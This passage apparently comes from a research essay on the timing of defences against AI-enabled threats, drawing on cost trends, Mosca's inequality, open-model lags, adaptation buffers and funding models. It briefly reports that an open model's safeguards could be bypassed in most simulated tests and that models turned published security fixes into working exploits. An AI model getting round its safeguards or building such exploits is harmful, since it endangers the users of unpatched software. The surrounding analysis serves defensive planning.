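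The AI companies have the best access to AI tools, and they still employ many people. METR found that human researchers were still in control at Anthropic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate, based on Epoch AI's data, that the headcount of AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared. Fast-growing companies hire for many reasons, so this growth is only weak evidence that their work still needs human judgement.

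AI will probably take over much of the line-by-line reading before it takes over deciding whether to trust the result. That would still make a large difference. Suppose AI labour is already 10 times cheaper in the job with 40% human work. Halving the cost of review would then save another $20, while making AI labour another 10 times cheaper would save about $5.

### Whether AI could make itself cheaper faster

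All these rates could change if AI speeds up the research that makes AI cheaper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a loop would keep accelerating by itself. Its model begins with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train an AI of a given ability. By one simple measure, this efficiency has grown 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year.

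A gain in efficiency affects later research in two ways. It changes how hard the next gain is to find, usually for the worse, because researchers have already used the easiest ideas. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the research. Call the direct effect *a*, the percentage change in the pace of new gains that follows from 1% more efficiency. Let *b* be the percentage by which 1% more efficiency raises AI capability, and *c* the percentage by which 1% more capability raises the pace of new gains. Progress keeps accelerating, even with no additional researchers or chips, if

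*a* + *bc* > 1.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* by itself is well below 1, and growth has continued because companies and governments kept putting more people on the research. For *bc* to make up the difference in AI, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that a point has added about 9% since coding agents came out, which is not yet enough, but the figure has been rising. They describe the calculation as tentative, and it relies partly on what AI engineers report about their own productivity.

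Progress can speed up for years without meeting this condition, as long as companies keep adding people and chips. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled therefore does not show that the condition has been met. If progress did accelerate, prices would probably fall faster too, since *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that models have become cheaper to train and cheaper to run at similar rates, excluding gains from better hardware. But Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI could become much better at improving AI than at other valuable work. Shortages of chips, data or human judgement could also weaken the feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

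Even if the pace doubled, so that the price of AI labour fell by a factor of 25 in a year instead of 5, the job with 40% human work would cost $42 after a year instead of $52. Recursive improvement would matter far more to the charity if it produced AI that people could trust to check the code.

### A range for planning

For work that AI can already do and a program can largely check, a planner can reasonably assume that the price of AI labour will fall by a factor of 3 to 10 a year. The lower figure is roughly the contribution of better algorithms alone, excluding cheaper chips and competition, and the higher one is the upper end of what Gundlach and colleagues measured. Roodman's factor of 13 is not much higher, but it draws partly on the steep early drops, and on mathematics, science and games rather than software repair. Both ends of the range assume that the buyer keeps switching to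 better-value models. A careful planner would also check that the plan still works if prices fall by only 40% a year, since Zhu's index was flat for the first seven months of 2026.

The range for a whole defence is much narrower. If 40% of the cost is human work whose price doesn't change, a fall of 3 to 10 times in the price of AI labour cuts the cost of the defence by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 after one year. A second year at the same rate cuts the remaining cost by only 12% to 22%. To get the defence for a tenth of today's price by next Christmas, the charity would need the price of AI labour to fall by Roodman's factor of 13 and human work to make up no more than about 2.5% of the present cost.

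## Deployment time and the arrival of the threat

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, so cryptographers need to replace that encryption almost everywhere before anyone builds one. Installing the replacement is slow, and they have planned around that for years.

### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that the switch would be "neither easy nor fast", and that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time must make it even sooner. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists. Mosca's inequality turns this into a test. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to move to quantum-safe encryption, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break the old kind. An organisation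 is already late if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 5 years to change its systems, and expects the quantum computer in 12. Anything it sends after year 2 will still be sensitive in year 12, but the hospital will keep using the old encryption until year 5. Attackers will be able to read the records sent between years 2 and 5, and the hospital could have prevented this only by starting the change three years ago.

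The time until the threat arrives can also shrink suddenly. In 2026 two papers sharply cut the estimates of how much quantum hardware an attacker would need, and Google's Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg set 2029 as their deadline for the switch. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda (2026) says he had drafted an article advising engineers to protect secret messages at once but take their time over digital signatures, because quantum-safe signatures are much larger and existing protocols assume small ones. That advice fits Mosca's inequality, since a signature only has to be unforgeable when somebody checks it, which makes *x* close to zero. A 2035 deadline left time to redesign the protocols carefully, but with a 2029 deadline he now wants engineers to fit the large signatures into the existing ones.

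It may already be too late to protect some equipment from quantum computers. Valsorda has heard of no progress on quantum-safe keys for the secure areas inside Intel and AMD processors, and new hardware takes years to reach users. Software can be slow too. His own file-encryption tool gained quantum-safe keys only recently, largely because he waited for a standards group to settle on a label. The group took almost two years, made no changes to the designs in that time, and would not have moved faster if programming had been easier.

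### The latest useful start

Most defences against dangerous uses of AI only have to be in place when the attack comes, so *x*, the time they must be in place before the threat arrives, is roughly zero. Screening DNA orders is one exception. DNA keeps for years in a freezer, so screening that begins just before the threat date would miss anything people had ordered earlier.

Without *x*, the test compares build time plus deployment time with the time left until the threat date. Rearranging it gives the last moment at which a team can begin and still be ready:

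latest useful start = threat date − deployment time − build time.

Suppose a defence takes 3 months to build and 12 to deploy, and the threat arrives in month 18. The team must start by month 3 to finish in time. If stronger AI could build the defence ten times faster, the build would take 0.3 months, but the team would still have to start by month 5.7. The table compares this with a defence that takes 12 months to build and 3 to deploy.

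| Defence | Latest start now | If building is 10 times faster | If deployment takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months to build, 12 to deploy | Month 3 | Month 5.7 | Month 9 |
| 12 months to build, 3 to deploy | Month 3 | Month 13.8 | Month 4.5 |

If building becomes *k* times faster, a build time of *B* months shrinks by *B*(1 − 1/*k*) months. The latest useful start moves later by the same amount, which can never exceed *B*. For the defence that is slow to deploy, even instant building would move that start by only three months, while halving the deployment time would move it by six. A stockpile of protective masks is an extreme case, because nearly the whole schedule depends on factories and warehouses.

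The faster tools also have to arrive in time. If AI's speed at the work doubles every four months, as in the charity's earlier calculations, AI will be ten times faster in month 13.3. A team that waited until then to start the slow-to-build defence would finish building it in month 14.5 and deploying it in month 17.5, about two weeks before the threat. The team would pay for about five weeks of work instead of a year's. But if the doubling took seven months, the tenfold speed-up would arrive in month 23, five months after the threat. Even at the four-month rate, a team that waited for the tenfold speed-up before starting the slow-to-deploy defence would be more than seven months late.

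Cheaper AI labour is a good reason to wait when building takes up most of the schedule, but it hardly matters when deployment takes most of the time. Both cases may apply to the charity's software. Browsers can update themselves within weeks, but a hospital scanner might take a year, so the same software can have a different latest useful start date for each. If the charity plans only for the browsers, it will start too late for the hospitals.

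Deployment time can also change. AI could help write the test reports and installation guides, and hospitals could begin their paperwork and staff training before the software is ready. In the first example, the charity could arrange three months of overlap now with a few phone calls. That would move the latest useful start to month 6, the same as if building were free and instant.

A defence deployed after the threat arrives can still be useful. A security fix that reaches hospitals three months late still protects them from then on, although attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. For some threats, such as an engineered pandemic, one successful attack during the delay could be catastrophic.

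### What fixes the threat date

The calculation treats the threat date as known, but it is uncertain. A planner can at least break the threat's arrival into steps. First, a developer trains the first model with the dangerous capability, then decides who may use it and with what safeguards. Later, someone releases an open-weight model with the same capability, and from then on anyone can remove its safeguards and run it unobserved.

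The date the threat arrives depends on the attacker. A government that can steal a model or train its own may have the capability almost as soon as the first developer does, and so may anyone who can get past the first model's safeguards. Most criminals probably have to wait for an open-weight model with the same capability, which will arrive after the first capable model by roughly the time open models take to catch up with closed ones.

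Epoch AI estimated that this lag across general abilities averaged four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This method is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of statistical resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the leading model's, the lag rose to six months. An earlier analysis with data up to October 2025 had found a lag of three months.

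The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Two open models of 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models that were four months older. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

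A newer estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of that range. The leading open model at the time was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Its score on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills matched what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier.

The lag can be much shorter or longer on particular skills. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April as the first model that could build sophisticated working attacks by itself. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on a test using flaws in part of the Chrome browser, the open model GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. By that measure, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up within four or five months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US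 models by a wide margin* reports that another open model, Kimi K3, remained far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks when British and American government institutes tested it together. A planner should therefore use the lag for the skill that the attack depends on, where anyone has measured it.

The general estimates may also be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. *How far behind are open models* puts the resulting error at almost a factor of two. Closed developers sometimes keep their best models unreleased, so outsiders may also underestimate how far ahead they are. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, whereas a determined attacker would. The open models were also much cheaper to run. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and its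 closed equivalent $12.50 on tasks that both always solved, so an attacker with little money could make many more attempts with the open model.

A long lag helps defenders only if they use the time to prepare. It seems sensible to plan for a lag of four months for hacking unless there is specific evidence of a longer one, because a defender loses much less by finishing early than by finishing late.

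A capability also doesn't cause harm as soon as it becomes available. In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, and he pointed out that little had visibly changed since the release of GLM-5.3. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He stressed that a flaw is only one part of an attack, since the attacker still has to, for example, get the victim to visit a malicious website.

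He is probably right that there is some delay between capability and widespread harm. But a month or two without visible damage was weak evidence that the delay is long, and a defender who relied on it would have had little time left by October.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner treats the lag as a chance to prepare. Her starting point is that training the best model in the world becomes more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability becomes rapidly cheaper. A government that tries to keep a fixed ability out of reach for ever therefore has to watch more and more people, with less and less success. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs ever less uranium, until the authorities have to monitor anyone who owns a large plot of land.

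She proposes using the time before the ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when capable models are widely available. In that time, governments and companies could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, get new defensive tools into widely used software, and plan how to recover from major attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that such adaptation was a crucial complement to restrictions on AI models.

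In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained why the buffer should exist. More efficient training lets small developers reach capabilities that were once beyond their budgets, but it also lets the largest developers get more from theirs. The largest developers therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and can warn others and help prepare defences before the capabilities spread. This depends on them looking for the dangers and telling people what they find.

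Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by offering selected ones early access to Mythos Preview. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In their view, the head start ended when GLM-5.3 arrived with safeguards that simple techniques could bypass in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. This is Anthropic's account of its own programme and a competitor's model, and the number of vulnerabilities found doesn't show how many repairs had reached users by August.

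The measured lag is too short for many defences. The defence that takes 3 months to build and 12 to deploy needs 15 months in all. If open models follow the first capable model by four to seven months, its builders have to start 8 to 11 months before that model exists. Building ten times faster would reduce this to roughly 5 to 8 months. A browser repair that takes a month to build and a month to deploy would fit inside the lag, so its builders could wait for the first capable model and use it for the work.

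Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide access, which postpones the threat, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, which lets work on defences begin earlier. For each month that access is delayed, work on every affected defence can start a month later and still be ready in time. Forecasting matters most for defences that are slow to deploy, because without it their builders can't know to begin before the first capable model appears. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that can help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had reported that its models were close to that point.

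Defenders lose part of the buffer when new capabilities are announced slowly. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards turned off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Just that April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on a much weaker network. The harder network had stronger security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open model of similar ability would arrive between January and April 2027. A defender who first learned of the capability from the December report would have one to four months left. This timeline is only an illustration, since AISI cautions that its estimated lag may not hold for the large jumps that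 closed models have made since April.

Toner doesn't claim that the buffers will be long enough. New techniques might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer. Several threats might also arrive within a year or two, along with economic and political upheaval. Some people reply that defenders can always use the newest AI against attackers who have older models. Toner thinks this will partly work in some cases. It will work best where deployment is quick, because a better model in the charity's office doesn't improve a scanner that still runs the old code.

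### Which capability comes first

The gap between a threat and its defence also depends on the order in which AI learns to do different things. The few months that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope to gain can reverse this order only if the gap is shorter than that. If a defence would have arrived two months after the threat, bringing it forward by three months puts it a month ahead. If it would have arrived 14 months after, the same gain still leaves it 11 months behind. The shorter gap is still worth having, but a funder who wants the defence to arrive first should look for pairs of capabilities that are likely to arrive close together.

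Extra effort speeds up a tool's arrival less when many others already want the tool. Forethought expects that it may bring popular and profitable tools forward by only weeks or a few months, because companies are already building them. Tools with fewer paying customers, or whose uses are harder to imagine, might arrive many months or even years earlier. This is a reason to work on tools such as those for treaty verification, which have hardly any market, rather than on general coding assistants.

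In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider how early work on defensive tools can fail. Companies may respond to a subsidised project by doing less of the same work themselves, leaving the tool no further ahead. Cheaper AI may later make the early work easy to repeat, or a new kind of AI may make it irrelevant, as deep learning did to older translation software. They answer that even a short-lived lead is valuable if it comes at a crucial time, and that markets may take a year or two to adjust. This is a good answer when the threat is near and its date roughly known, but a weaker one when the threat may be five years away, because the lead might disappear before anyone needs it.

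Cotra's plan for the critical period could also be disrupted if AI capabilities develop in an unlucky order. If AI became extremely good at AI research but stayed mediocre at biology or policy, developers would have a great deal of AI labour for making stronger AI, while defenders would have little that they could use before the period ended. This order is at least plausible, because AI research is what the leading companies most want to automate and programs can score much of it.

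The threat arriving before the defence is less of a worry for software, because attackers and defenders both need the skill of finding flaws and gain it at the same time if they have the same access to the model. Whether attacks or repairs come first depends on who gets the model first and how quickly repairs reach users. In biology the defender may be at more of a disadvantage. Written advice from an AI could help an attacker as soon as the model is available, while a vaccine still has to be tested in trials and manufactured. A funder can therefore wait with more confidence for AI to repair software than for AI to produce a vaccine in time.

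### When a defence helps the attacker

Defensive work can bring the threat date closer. Attackers can use the charity's flaw-finding tools too, and anyone who compares the old code with the repaired code can see what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 reliably turned Mozilla's published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the updates reached users, using about $1,000 worth of computing. If nobody else had noticed a flaw, publishing the repair sets the threat date, and attackers know where to look for as long as deployment takes.

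A defence can also bring threats closer indirectly, if work on it speeds up AI research in general and dangerous capabilities arrive sooner as a result. Suppose a project gets one defence ready three months earlier but brings all threats forward by one month. That defence gains two months overall, but every other defence loses one. Forethought accepts that this is a real drawback of some projects, such as automating research with methods that would carry over to AI development. It considers the effect very small for tools such as automated negotiation, which are far from the core of AI progress and may even draw talented people away from it.

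The main reply to the worry about published tools is that keeping them secret helps only for a limited time. If open models are four to seven months behind, attackers will soon be able to find many of the same flaws without help, and any flaw the charity has left unrepaired will still be there. A repair also keeps working once a user has installed it, while attackers gain less from seeing it as more machines update. How much they gain in the meantime depends on deployment, which defenders can partly control. Defenders can give a new tool to trusted maintainers first, as Anthropic did, and publish a repair only when the update is ready to release.

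This reply is strong for browsers, which can update most of their users quickly, but much weaker for hospital scanners that will run the old code for another year. A complete rewrite probably reveals less than a small repair, because changing everything at once doesn't point to a particular flaw, but a patient attacker could still compare the two versions. Before publishing anything, the charity should find out how long its slowest users will take to install the new code, and whether they can keep the old machines off the internet until then.

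## Choosing a start date under uncertainty

The latest useful start date depends on when the threat will arrive, which nobody knows. A planner can still compare the harm that waiting another month might cause with the money it would save, and this is often enough to decide whether to start.

### The cost of one more month

Suppose a defence costs *K* today and its cost falls at a steady rate *c* a month, so that in month *t* it costs *K*·exp(−*ct*). Until the defence is in use, each month carries a chance *h* of an attack that does damage *D*. This chance is the hazard rate, the probability that the harm happens in a given month if it has not happened yet. Delaying by a month adds *hD* to the expected damage and saves about *cK*. Ignoring interest, the team should start now if

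*hD* > *cK*.

Otherwise it should wait until the cost has fallen to *hD*/*c*, which happens in month

*t* = ln(*cK*/*hD*)/*c*.

Suppose a defence costs $100 million and gets 10% cheaper each month, and the chance of an attack is 1% a month. Waiting a month saves $10 million. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, waiting a month also adds $100 million in expected damage, so the team should start now. If an attack would do $500 million of damage, waiting a month adds only $5 million, so the team should wait about seven months, until the defence costs $50 million.

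Waiting saves less if $500 million of damage is at stake than it could lose if $10 billion is. With $500 million at stake, a seven-month wait lowers the total of spending and expected damage from $100 million to about $85 million. With $10 billion at stake, the expected total after the same wait is about $743 million. A planner who can't tell which damage figure is right should start now if the larger one has a probability of more than about 5%.

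As with faster tools, a faster fall in cost doesn't justify a much longer wait. With $500 million at stake, no value of *c* justifies waiting longer than 7.4 months.

If the danger is growing, build and deployment time affect the cost of delay. A team that starts a month late finishes a month late, so the extra month without protection comes at the end of the project, and the planner should use the hazard rate for that month. Suppose the defence takes 15 months and the hazard rate doubles every six. By month 15 the rate is 5.7%, and a month's delay costs $28 million even in the $500 million case, so the team should start now.

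A tight budget has the opposite effect. If each dollar the funder saves could prevent five dollars of harm elsewhere, the $10 million saved by waiting a month is worth $50 million. With $10 billion at stake, the team should still start now, but with $500 million at stake, it should wait 23 months instead of seven.

### When the threat may come early or late

A constant hazard rate doesn't suit a threat that depends on one event, such as the release of a particular open-weight model. Suppose the threat arrives in month 18 with probability *p* and otherwise in month 48, and that the defence takes 15 months to build and deploy. Starting now costs $100 million, and the defence is ready before either date. Waiting two years cuts the cost to $10 million but delays the defence until month 39.

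If the damage would be $1 billion, the expected cost of waiting is $10 million plus $1 billion × *p*. This is less than $100 million only if *p* is below 9%.

The late price of $10 million assumes that nearly all the work gets cheaper. If people do 40% of the work by cost and their pay stays the same, the defence will still cost about $45 million in two years, using the earlier estimates for AI labour. Waiting is better if the probability of an early threat is below the value in the table.

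| Damage | Late defence costs $10 million | Late defence costs $45 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 18% | 11% |
| $1 billion | 9% | 5.5% |
| $10 billion | 0.9% | 0.55% |

A planner who replaces the two dates with their average can make an expensive mistake. If *p* is 30%, waiting has an expected cost of $310 million, compared with $100 million for starting now. Waiting would still look safe to this planner, because the average threat date is month 39, exactly when the late defence would be ready.

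If the two dates were certain, the team could wait until month 3 and still be ready by month 18. With costs falling 10% a month, waiting would save about $26 million but leave no margin for error. The expected loss would exceed the saving if the three-month delay had more than a 2.6% chance of letting an attack through.

The threat might also arrive in month 12. Neither plan would be ready by then, so this possibility doesn't favour either one, but it may be a reason to add a quicker measure, such as disconnecting old hospital scanners from the internet. Suppose such a stopgap costs $20 million, takes three months and halves the damage from an attack. The table compares the plans when the threat has a 10% chance of arriving in month 12, a 15% chance in month 18 and a 75% chance in month 48. An attack does $1 billion of damage if nothing is in place.

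| Plan | Spending | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Wait two years | $10 million | $250 million | $260 million |
| Stopgap, and start now | $120 million | $50 million | $170 million |
| Stopgap, and wait two years | $30 million | $125 million | $155 million |

Without the stopgap, the team should start the full defence now. The stopgap makes waiting slightly better, because an early attack would do less harm. If the stopgap prevented less than 40% of the damage, starting now would still be better.

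### Irreversible spending and irreversible harm

These comparisons assume that the planner learns nothing while waiting. If new information may arrive, keeping the decision open has its own value, which economists call option value.

For a firm considering an irreversible project, option value is usually a reason to wait. McDonald and Siegel (1982) pointed out in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that the rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs leaves this value out. In the published version (1986), they found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the approach in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

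Suppose a defence costs $100 million and there is an even chance that the threat is real. If it is real, the defence prevents $300 million of harm. The average benefit is $150 million, so building now gains $50 million on average. Now suppose the funder will know in six months whether the threat is real. If it waits and builds only if the threat is real, it has an even chance of gaining $200 million, or $100 million on average. Waiting is therefore better, even though the average benefit of building now exceeds the cost.

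In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions in which one option does irreversible damage. A government that lets a developer destroy a wild valley cannot restore it if people later find they valued it more than they thought. If the government protects the valley, it can still allow development later. Similarly, a hospital can stop paying for a defence it turns out not to need, but it cannot recover patients' privacy after somebody has published their records.

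The calculation above changes if an attack can come during the six months of waiting. Let *a* be the chance of such an attack if the threat is real. Waiting is then worth $100 million × (1 − *a*), which is still better than building now as long as *a* is below 50%. But if the defence would prevent $3 billion of harm, building now is worth $1.4 billion and waiting is worth $1.45 billion × (1 − *a*), so the funder should wait only if *a* is below about 3.4%. Waiting gives the funder the same information in both cases, but the funder can accept much less risk of an attack when more harm is at stake.

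So a defender shouldn't adopt the doubling rule from business investment, because McDonald and Siegel assumed well-diversified investors, who can offset a loss on one project with gains on others, while a society can't diversify away a pandemic. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, found that irreversibility usually calls for smaller early commitments, but that if costs change over time, the best early commitment may be larger, smaller or the same.

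### Paying for a first stage

A funder can often pay for part of a defence rather than all or none of it. Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, studied projects that earn nothing until they are complete but whose owners can adjust their spending as information arrives. A valuation that assumes a fixed spending plan is a poor guide to such projects.

Return to the threat that arrives in month 18 or month 48. Suppose the first three months of work cost $10 million and reveal which date is right. If the threat is early, the team spends the other $90 million and finishes on time. If not, it stops and completes the defence two years later for $10 million. In millions of dollars, the expected cost is

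10 + 90*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 20 + 80*p*.

At *p* = 20%, the staged plan comes to $36 million, compared with $100 million for committing to everything now and $210 million for waiting. It is cheaper than waiting whenever *p* is above about 1.1%, and never more expensive than committing now.

A $10 million first stage probably won't provide perfect information. If it misses half of all early threats, the staged plan is best only when *p* is between about 2% and 15%. At 20%, the staged plan's expected cost is $128 million, so the funder should commit to the whole defence. The first stage is therefore most useful when an early threat is fairly unlikely, or when the team has good reason to expect to detect it in advance.

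Majd and Pindyck also found that uncertainty discourages investment more strongly when investors are free to adjust their plans. Holding back may be sensible for a firm, but a defensive project that pauses whenever the outlook is unclear may miss the last date when starting would still be useful. Before paying for the first stage, the funder should decide what finding would make it stop, and by what date it must go ahead even if it has learned nothing.

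A first stage can also show how long the work takes and what it costs. The charity might learn more about its schedule from installing new code in one hospital than from any forecast of attackers' abilities.

### How much effort to aim at an early threat

Other people will also work on the problem, and they will have more time if the threat comes late. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that this is a reason to give early threats more attention than their probability alone would justify. His main example was AI safety research, but the argument applies to any risk with an uncertain date.

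He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort spent on it. An extra hour of work is then worth about 1/*x*, where *x* is the total effort the problem will receive before people need a solution. If the early version of a problem will receive a tenth as much work as the late version, an extra hour on the early version is ten times as useful.

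Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives within 20 years of 2015 with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. The value of work aimed at the early case, divided by the value of work aimed at the late case, is

(*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₛ),

where s stands for soon and l for later. Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant present work will be to it, and *r* is the total effort it will receive. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work on the early case about three times as valuable.

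That calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which effort grows exponentially and a 1% increase today means 1% more effort at every later date. The comparison then depends on how much work each case has already received. With a median of 3 for the ratio between those amounts, the result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the late case about 50% more valuable than work on the early one. He thought the truth probably lay between the two extremes.

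Five people's estimates of the ratio of total effort ranged from 1.4 to 30, and Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. He also warned that the result depended heavily on the logarithm. With his other medians unchanged, both versions favour the early case once its probability is above 25%. Many people would now put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 higher than that, though the other ratios have surely changed since 2015 as well.

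### How fast to spend a fund

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to find the best spending schedule. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The paper models a single funder that controls all the money for reducing risks from AGI and spends it on research or on influence over AI developers. Unspent money grows, and the funder wants to maximise the chance that things go well whenever AGI arrives.

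A simple version, without influence, shows how it works. The fund *M* earns interest at a rate *r* and shrinks with spending *x*, while the stock of research *R* grows with spending but at a diminishing rate:

d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x*

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^η.

If AGI arrives in year *t*, the chance of success is

1/(1 + exp(−*l*(*R* − *R*₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve, so extra research helps little at first, a great deal around *R*₀, and little again after that. The constant *l* sets how steep the middle is. The funder chooses *x* for each year to maximise the chance of success averaged over all the years in which AGI might arrive. In the full model, Cook and Corlouer set η at 0.3 for research, so doubling spending makes the stock grow only 1.23 times as fast. They also let influence fade and become more expensive as others compete for it.

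They thought funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year. The best rate in most of their cases was far higher. The table gives the approximate average for 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of success | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

A harder problem raises the best spending rate when AGI is near but lowers it when AGI is further away, probably because of the S-shaped curve. If AGI is distant, a funder with a hard problem can let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is near, the funder has no time for that. The best schedule raised the chance of success by 2% to 39% relative to spending a constant 4% a year. The 2% gain was in the hardest and slowest case, where timing hardly mattered.

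Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook chose the values and said, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." More than half of the wealth he used to estimate the starting fund belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after the article came out. In the model, halving the starting fund reduces the chance of success by about 31%, and a much smaller fund makes saving more attractive.

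When Cook later replaced his single guesses with ranges and drew values from them at random, the best constant spending rate fell to between 4% and 6% a year. Among plans that changed rate in 2030, the best was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% a year after. He cautioned that he had used few samples. The results still supported the conclusion that funders were spending too little, but they no longer supported spending a third of the fund in a year.

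*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents an earlier model in which the recommended spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even when AGI was expected soon. It concludes that short timelines may mean spending faster if the model is correct, but acknowledges that the model is not correct.

Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out outside research. If universities and companies will solve the problem anyway, the funder's schedule matters little. The model also assumes a single funder, which makes the calculation easier than the real decision, because a funder with a tenth of the money has to consider how the others will respond to its spending.

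The main results leave out AI labour that makes the work cheaper, which is a more serious omission for a choice between building defences now and building them later. Cook and Corlouer suggest approximating the effect of such labour with a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows that AGI is coming and can spend much of its remaining money at a different rate of return. Such a period might exist if developers move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, as Bostrom (2026) favours under many assumptions. But Cook has since said that the fire alarm part of the model is "subtly problematic", as the economist Phil Trammell had pointed out, and that he has not calculated corrected results. This doesn't affect the rates in the table, which assume no fire alarm, but the later results with random inputs allow for one and so need more caution.

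Cook and Corlouer built an alternative model, in which a group can either build up its skills and resources or use them on work that soon loses its value. The group should use up to about 3% of its capacity a year on this short-lived work if AGI is expected in 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if AGI is expected in 2030. This model is closer to the choice facing a defender whose tools may be obsolete in two years. Its results suggest that the case for spending quickly is much stronger for work that lasts.

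The best time to spend money may also differ from the best time to work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares the value of effort if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that, for reducing the risk of AI takeover, direct work probably achieves most if automation comes early in the next 2 to 10 years, and funding if it comes later in that period. A funder can invest money for years and may later be able to hire many AI workers with it, but a programmer can't save working hours for later.

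Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its conclusions are about AI takeover rather than hospital scanners. But the difference between money and working time still applies to the charity, which could put its programmers to work now and save most of its AI labour budget for later.

### Planning across a wide spread of dates

*Broad Timelines*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in March 2026, argues that people should plan for both short and long timelines instead of choosing between them. Ord's median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80% confidence range runs from 3 to 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting powerful AI soon, also gives a wide range of dates. He considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at almost every mental task, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then and about a 10% chance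 that it will take more than 25 years.

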